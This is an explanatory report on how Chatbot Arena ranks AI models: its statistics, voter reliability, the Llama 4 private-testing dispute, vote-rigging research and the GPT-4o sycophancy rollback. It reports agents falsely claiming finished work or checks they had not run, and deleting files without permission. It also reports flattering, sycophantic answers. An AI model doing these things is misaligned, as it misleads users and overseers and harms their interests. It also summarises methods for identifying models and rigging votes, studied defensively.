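Two models can differ greatly on one topic and hardly at all on another. The founders compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's free, open-weight Llama 2 70B, using 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to Elo leads of nearly 590 and about 23 points.

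An AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, decided these comparisons, and it may have favoured its close relative, GPT-4. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. But this bias would probably have helped GPT-4 on both topics, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference between them. Arena now has separate rankings for different kinds of work, and one for writing or documents would be more useful to the office than the overall list.

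### Style control

Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. Such answers may be better, or they may just look more carefully prepared. In August 2024, Arena's researchers introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that tries to separate the effect of style from that of substance. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added four features of each answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

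The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so the same gap counts for more when the answers are short. A 20-token gap gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Because a model's answers vary in length from one comparison to the next, the calculation can then estimate how much voters reward extra length.

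In an invented example, model A leads model B by 40 points, so it wins 56% of the votes between them. A's answers typically run to 600 tokens and B's to 400, a length difference of 200/1,000, or 0.2. If a difference of this size is estimated to be worth 50 points, A's 40-point lead becomes a 10-point deficit, and A would be expected to win only 49% of votes between answers of equal length and similar formatting.

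The real adjustment changed the ranking noticeably. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini had ranked surprisingly high but fell below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rose, as did Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a separate list for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to joint first and Llama 3.1 405B to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

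The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. An answer to a maths question may be long because it shows the working, and a reader may be right to prefer it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such answers from padded ones, and they propose randomised experiments to find out more. Arena later introduced a similar control for the emotional tone of answers, which has the same limitation. The office might reasonably use either ranking, but the style-controlled one is probably more relevant if its staff want brief replies that they can send without editing.

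### Who votes, and what they can't check

By January 2024, the site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The average prompt was 95 tokens long, and most conversations ended after one exchange. By comparison, the office's emails take about 1,000 tokens to read. The founders expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoyed trying new models, and warned that chat on a website might not resemble how businesses use them. The crowd is much larger now and may have changed.

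Published totals of Arena's votes conflict because they don't all count the same thing. In January 2026, LMArena announced 50 million votes since the previous May, covering text, images, video, search and web development. Five months later, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of side-by-side comparisons at more than 10 million. This is too low to be the total for the whole site, so it probably covers only some of the rankings or is out of date. Arena's chief executive has given a figure of 82 million. The January count would have reached about that by June if votes had kept arriving at the same pace, so 82 million is probably the total for all the rankings. None of these figures shows how many votes a particular model has, which determines the margin of error on its rating.

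A voter can easily tell whether the reply to the tenant is polite, but not whether it is right about the landlord's legal duty to repair the boiler. The site doesn't require the voter to check. The voter also sees only one attempt by each model, so a model that gives a good answer nine times out of ten looks the same as one that always does. Voters can't take price into account because the models are anonymous.

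In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people rate answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Flattery can also win a vote without the voter noticing. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

The founders' main evidence that votes are reliable comes from a sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers without seeing the models' names. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked the facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83% of the time, and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed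 most of the gap between the two agreement rates to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo usually won. Against Llama 2, it won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% of the first student's. Ignoring ties, two people voting randomly at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, but the crowd and this student agreed only 72.8% of the time. In the other three comparisons between the crowd and a student, agreement was about 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. Agreement between the students was only about 4 and 11 points above chance, so the crowd and the students disagreed partly because people differ about which answer is better.

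The votes did identify the stronger model in both cases, which is what a ranking needs. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of votes, although they make the gaps between models look smaller. In the comparison with Llama 2, the crowd's votes imply a lead of about 250 points for GPT-4 Turbo, while the students' judgements imply 330 to 370. Shared biases, such as a liking for long answers, don't cancel out however many people vote. The study also compared models of very different strengths, and agreement is probably lower for the close contests at the top of the ranking.

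### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. There are too many possible sets to try, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then deleted those votes and recalculated every rating exactly. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or about one or two in every 50,000, was enough to change the leader.

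Some votes affect the ranking much more than others. If a leading model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, another win barely raises its rating, but a loss lowers it much more. When the top two models are nearly level, deleting a couple of such losses can reverse their order. The answers in the influential comparisons tended to be similar in content, so another visitor might easily have voted the other way.

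The result describes a worst case. If Arena lost 0.003% of its votes at random, the leader would almost certainly stay the same. If two models already share first place because their intervals overlap, it matters little which has the higher rating. The danger is in treating the top model as a clear winner, as a developer's advertising might. Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem, and Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred fake votes can change the top ranks.

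The researchers found that rankings based on human votes were no more fragile overall than those based on AI judges. MT-Bench, a smaller test with carefully written prompts and expert judges, was noticeably more stable. This suggests that better questions and more careful judges could make Arena's ranking more stable, although Arena would lose some of the variety that comes from an open website.

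### Agent Mode and the Alignment Index

Comparing two answers side by side works well for a short letter but is impractical when a model spends an hour building a website. For longer jobs, Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which a single model works through a task with tools such as a web browser and a command line. Arena counted 160,480 of these tasks in one week, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research and lookup. In about a third of the sessions, the model was reading at least 128,000 tokens by the last turn, more than a thousand times the length of the average prompt in the founders' data.

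Arena gives each session to a randomly chosen model, so that differences in results are due to the models and not to the people who chose them. The first version of the agent ranking used five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** the user presses a button to approve or disapprove of the result.
- **Praise and complaints:** the user writes something like "looks great" or "this is broken".
- **Steerability:** the user corrects the model and then accepts or rejects its new attempt.
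- **Recovery from errors:** the model makes a mistake on the command line, and Arena counts how many more commands it needs before one works.
- **Invented tools:** the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena compares a model's results with the average for all models. If users approved 60% of tasks overall and 66% of those done by one model, that model's effect would be 6 percentage points. Arena then averages the effects across the signals.

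The last two signals come from the computer's response, so a model can't improve them with a likeable tone, but the first three still depend on a user who may not notice a fault. Arena also found that some models present a job as complete when part of it is undone, which it calls bluffing. A user who believes them might well press the approve button.

Arena revised the method in November 2026 and now has separate indexes for coding, office work and chat. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models. At their highest settings, the three models that the office is considering came out in the same order as on the Intelligence Index: Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,487 points, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1,258 and Muse Ember 1,093. (These scores resemble Elo ratings, but they don't come from paired votes, so the 64% rule doesn't necessarily apply.)

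The costs differ far more than the scores. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2, $1.73 with Sol and $0.02 with Ember. Fable 5.2 came second on task completion, just behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, so much of its 107-point overall lead comes from the other signals. A company that cares mainly about finished work would have reason to try Sonnet first.

In October 2026, Arena added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and measures how closely their actions match what people intended. An article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), lists three of the faults the index covers: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading models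 sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

Voters comparing two answers would often miss these faults, since they see what a model wrote but not what it did. The results also differ from the coding ranking. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first Alignment Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth, according to IT之家. A buyer giving a model access to important files might reasonably accept a lower coding score in return for fewer unwanted actions.

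### A referee paid by the players

Arena is free for visitors. The company makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Developers can also use the service to test versions of a model before release, according to the research firm Sacra.

Arena's annualised revenue, its current rate of income projected over a full year, rose from $30 million around the start of the year to $100 million in June 2026. Constantin notes that customers pay by usage, so this income could fall quickly if they tested less. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

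Arena therefore depends on payments from companies whose models it ranks, as TechCrunch points out in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. A low rank could annoy a large customer, and if Arena relies on a few such customers, it has a reason to avoid decisions that hurt them. The problem isn't entirely new, since Google and Microsoft helped support the original research project.

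Arena's founders answer that the company has "structural neutrality", and it describes itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs. Its rules partly support this. Arena publishes its ranking code, some of its voting data and a log of changes to its methods. Once it starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test and publishes the score whatever the result. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody believed.

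Outsiders can use the published code and data to check the calculation, and might notice if Arena simply added points to a customer's rating. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so they can't reproduce the whole ranking or see everything that happened before a model joined it. The rule against stopping a test applies only to public models, and a developer can test several unreleased versions privately and withdraw any of them.

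## Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing on Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, and advertised it with an Arena rating from a different model. Its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, credited 1,417 points to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Readers couldn't download that version, though few would have guessed this.

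The experimental version of Maverick ranked second on Arena, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Arena added the released version only afterwards, and it ranked lower. If the property-management office had chosen Maverick for its second place, it would have got the lower-ranked version.

In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and promised to update its policies. But Arena was partly to blame, because the policy that LMSYS (2024) published a year earlier already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use.

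Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could come near the top of Arena, and that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. The interview appears in Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*. Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times more bluntly that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

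It isn't clear why voters liked the experimental version so much. The Decoder suggests they liked its detailed, clearly formatted answers, but the model dropped only three places under style control. Length and formatting, at least as Arena measures them, may not fully explain its appeal.

### The 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared later that month, found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena in the weeks before Llama 4 came out. Arena showed the models to visitors under codenames and gave the results privately to Meta, which didn't have to publish any of them.

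The study's 13 researchers came from Cohere Labs and several universities and institutes. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere's models compete on Arena, and the researchers disclose that they began the study after one of them seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, but it could also supply evidence other outsiders lacked, including the prompts Arena had sent to its models.

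To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 random comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Meta had 27 private models, Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta was also preparing to release Llama 4 during this period, so its count may be higher than usual.

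### Why the best of several scores is too high

Luck in who votes can make a model's measured rating higher or lower than its true one. With around 1,200 votes, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is about 10 points.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1,400 and a standard error of 10 points. Most of the scores will fall between 1,390 and 1,410, but one or two will probably be higher by chance. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 1,415, or 1.5 standard errors too high. With 27 variants, it will be about 1,420, or two standard errors too high. If the developer publishes only that score, the model's rating will be about 20 points higher than it should be.

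| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in points, with a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Users would hardly notice a gain of 20 points, but it can move a model up several places. In a copy of the leaderboard that Willison saved on 17 April 2025, the second- and fifth-highest ratings were 15 points apart.

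The inflation caused by luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score is 15 points too high after 1,200 private votes, another 1,200 votes after release will reduce the excess to about 7.5 points, and 10,800 new votes will reduce it to about 1.5. The inflation is greatest at launch, when the developer is advertising the score and journalists are writing about it.

In practice, variants differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of the ten variants typically vary by 30 points, with the same standard error of 10. The highest score will be about 49 points above the variants' average. About 44 of those points will reflect a real difference in how often voters prefer that variant, and only 5 will be luck. Private testing then mainly finds the version that voters like best. This is useful if voters prefer the better model, but they may also favor a more charming one. Meta did not release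 the version that scored so well.

The researchers also tried the method on the real site. In March 2025, they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Cohere had considered both variants good enough to be release candidates, so it could have gained 38 points by choosing the one that Arena's voters preferred.

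### Unequal exposure and data

Arena didn't show all models equally often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest share for a Reka model was 3.3%. More comparisons make a model's rating more precise and can also give its developer more data. When a model runs on its developer's own API, the developer receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send to the model. A developer whose model ran on somebody else's computers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model.

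*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. It put the combined share of 83 open-weight models at 29.7%, and that of 41 fully open-source models, whose developers share more than the trained parameters, at 8.9%. Testing several variants also brought in more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

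These prompts are valuable partly because some of them recur. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer that trains on one month's prompts will therefore have seen some of the next month's test, as can happen with a public benchmark.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training material. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

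| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge slightly declined. The improvement was evidently specific to prompts like Arena's, or to the kind of answer the judge preferred there. The researchers did not try to find the best mixture, so a company that did could probably gain more. But they started with a small model that lost three-quarters of its comparisons, and a leading model would have less room to improve.

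### Models that disappeared

The study also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The lack of notice seems a stronger complaint than the fairly modest difference between these groups, since a developer might not have known that its model's rating had stopped changing.

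Retiring a model can distort the ranking if visitors' requests change afterwards. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that Arena retired early would have missed the requests it handled best. In a simulation, the researchers gave four invented models different strengths on two kinds of task, then gradually shifted the comparisons from one kind to the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

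In a second simulation, the researchers restricted which models could be compared directly. The Bradley-Terry calculation can compare two models that were never matched against each other only if a chain of other comparisons connects them. When the connections were too sparse, four of seven models were ranked in the wrong places. Both simulations show how removals could damage a ranking, but the researchers chose the numbers and didn't measure the effect of Arena's actual removals.

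### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes but disputed most of the findings and denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It said larger laboratories submitted more models because they developed more. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

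This is a good answer to the charge that Arena kept smaller developers out, but a poor one to the charge of secrecy. The LMSYS policy explained how to test an unreleased model anonymously but didn't mention testing several variants and choosing one. A small developer could have read it carefully without realising that a competitor might test 27 variants. LMArena has promised to state this explicitly in future, which supports the charge.

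LMArena reported scores of 1,069 and 1,054 for the two identical copies, slightly closer than in the study, and noted that their confidence intervals overlapped. The difference was therefore within the normal range of chance, as expected for identical models. But a developer that publishes the best of several scores benefits from such chance differences, so LMArena's point doesn't answer the criticism.

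Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Both figures come from a simulation. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers drew the variants' scores from a bell curve and chose its width themselves, which determined the result. Arena's own simulation, using real votes, found a gain of around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The method in the table above gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 variants would score about 14 points too high.

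The note also argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is less convincing because the model voters prefer is not reliably the most useful one.

The dispute about open models' share of the data is mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused the study of reporting only 8.8%. The study's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, because visitors preferred this. That is reasonable for a free website that needs people to return, but it gives the companies with the best models more data for training their next ones.

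LMArena objected to the training experiment on the grounds that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the 112% improvement in win rate is not firm evidence about Arena ratings. The researchers had cited a 98.6% correlation between the Arena-Hard and Arena rankings. But rankings that match closely for ordinary models can still differ for a model trained specifically for one of them. Training on Arena data probably improves a model's Arena rating, but nobody has shown by how much.

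The remaining criticism, smaller but still serious, is that developers could test many variants, choose the best and keep the number secret. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first replies avoided this point. He asked for a footnote beside each leading score giving the number of variants the developer had tested and their results. Readers could then tell a company whose models all score well from one that got lucky or tuned a single version for the voters.

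### What the rules allow now

By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that every developer could test several variants before release. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models from 15 June. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena improved the reweighting that offsets some models appearing more often than others in late July. This change doesn't give the other developers any more data.

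Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough fresh votes have come in, though Arena doesn't specify how many. Arena had originally planned to use the label only when a developer tested more than ten models at once, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's full release must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, but they wouldn't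 stop a company from tuning a model to please voters and then releasing it.

Developers can still test several variants, see the scores privately and withdraw any they don't like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The policy does neither, and it doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested. Arena defends the practice in its *FAQ*, saying that AI companies already test many variations internally and that Arena lets the public take part. This is a fair argument for private testing, but Arena could allow it and still publish the number of variants tested.

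Arena seems to have become less open about its voting data. In 2025, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, but under its current policy it promises only a fraction of the data. Arena still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models. The policy requires only 20% of comparisons to be between two public models, so private tests could make up a large part of the site's traffic.

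Arena has also changed how it displays ranks. According to its *Ranking method*, it now gives every model a unique rank based on its score alone, next to the range of ranks that the model's confidence interval allows. The range helps careful readers see how uncertain the rank is. But companies will prefer to advertise the single rank, which a few lucky points can now be enough to change.

### Fake votes

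Private testing uses real votes selectively, but somebody could also try to add dishonest votes if they could work out which model had written an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers who worked with Arena's developers, found that hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this. Models have recognisable patterns of wording, and a fairly simple program could identify a particular model's answers with about 95% accuracy.

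The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Because any one model appears in only a small share of comparisons, an attacker would have needed about 18,000 requests for the first move and 206,000 for the second. That many requests would be hard to hide on a site that limits how often each visitor can vote.

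Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attack could be much more efficient. The Bradley-Terry model calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third. By using comparisons that didn't involve the model they were promoting, they could raise its rank with hundreds of votes. They too worked on a copy of Arena, with 1.7 million past votes, and reported the weakness to Arena before publishing.

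Arena already had bot protection, voting limits and checks for suspicious users, and after the first study it began to add login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. In July 2025, it strengthened its filter for conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which models are answering. Such conversations account for less than 4% of votes. It also tightened its limit on repeated copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Two months later, it started excluding users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

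These measures make an attack harder, but Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that Arena would need to keep developing stronger ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that Arena tells developers when their private tests begin and which codenames their models have, which could help a developer's staff rig the vote. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though a careful attempt would be designed to look like ordinary voting.

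## Two cases in which popularity and quality diverged

Even without fake votes or selective testing, a popular model isn't necessarily a good one. People may like something that is bad for them, or choose something because others have. OpenAI ran into the first problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, even though users had liked it in trials. The best evidence on the second comes from an experiment with unknown songs.

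### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

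OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Suppose the manager of the property-management office has written an angry letter to a tenant who is late with the rent, and asks a model whether it is fair. One answer advises her to rewrite it, and another tells her that she has every right to be angry. The scores in this example are invented:

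| | Other signals | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% for thumbs | Total with 40% for thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 80 | 50 | 74 | 68 |
| Flattering answer | 60 | 90 | 66 | 72 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the other signals still give the candid answer a higher score. OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

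Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual fixed tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the new version.

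The warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release, an exercise that OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague impression against two sets of good numbers. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

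The fixed tests didn't check for the fault, and the A/B test measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to win. Good results were therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives a more critical account. A version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, at a time when daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. According to the newspaper, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but the company overruled them. OpenAI maintains that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

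Removing the thumbs data from training might not solve the problem. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that releasing updates only if they improve user retention is very similar to reinforcement learning. The company keeps only the changes that bring users back, whatever the developers intended.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. Anthropic has found the same problem in Claude. In May 2026, Willison quoted its finding of sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

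### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on how they rate flattering advice and how it affects them. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

The researchers first checked how common such advice was. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Across the whole study, which included ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

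In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The researchers had set up the model either to approve or to disapprove, and chose at random which version each person got. This table shows the estimated effect of approval, in points on a seven-point scale:

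| | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

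Participants rated the approving answers higher even though those answers left them less willing to apologise or put things right. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair". Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

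Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. In the live chats, nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to keep their position. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States.

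Each person rated only one answer or conversation, so the experiments are a better guide to thumbs-up data than to Arena's votes. An Arena visitor sees two answers and may notice that one is flattering, but may also enjoy that one more. Cheng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect most people to mark the flattering answer down.

### The Music Lab experiment

Copying is hard to study in a real market. If everybody uses the same model, an observer can't rerun the year to see whether another model would have won with a different start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market eight times at once.

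The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. A participant could click on a song, listen to it, rate it and then download it for free. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight separate groups, called worlds, and also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The independent group's choices were the measure of quality, because nobody in it knew what the others had picked.

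The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, 7,192 people saw them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first. Each world had about 700 members.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient. If m_i is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, the formula is:

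G = (sum of |m_i − m_j| over every ordered pair of songs) / 2S

The result is 0 when every song has the same share and close to 1 when one song has all the downloads. Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 0.25, while shares of 70, 20, 7 and 3% give about 0.54. To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the gaps in a song's share between each pair of worlds. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world, 4% in another and 9% in a third has gaps of 2, 5 and 7 points, which average about 4.7.

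In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. Popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. The worlds also differed from one another by more than random halves of the independent group did, so knowing a song's quality was not enough to predict its success. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the songs were sorted by popularity. (The comparison between the two experiments is less clean than the comparisons within each, because the layout and the audience changed too. The share of women rose from 36% to 74%.)

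Better songs still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The median participant listened to only one of the 48 songs, so a good song could fail because few people heard it. Similarly, an office choosing a language model may have time to try two or three out of hundreds, and a published ranking is an easy way to pick them.

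### Turning the ranking upside down

Salganik and Watts went further in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let people download songs normally for a while, then reversed the ranking and the displayed download counts, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

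The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks such mistakes usually correct themselves if people keep choosing for long enough. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he points out that the best song had already recovered by the end of the inversion experiment. Among the later participants, it beat the song that had replaced it at the top by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. He also reanalysed the 2006 experiments and found that popularity moved closer to quality in 15 of the 16 worlds from the first half of the downloads to the second.

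His explanation is that a worse option can keep its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would prefer option A if they chose alone, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If later groups go halfway between their own taste and the displayed share, 55% of the second group will choose A, which reduces the displayed share to 75%. Continuing van de Rijt's example with groups of equal size gives:

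| Group | Displayed share for A | Share of this group choosing A | Running total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
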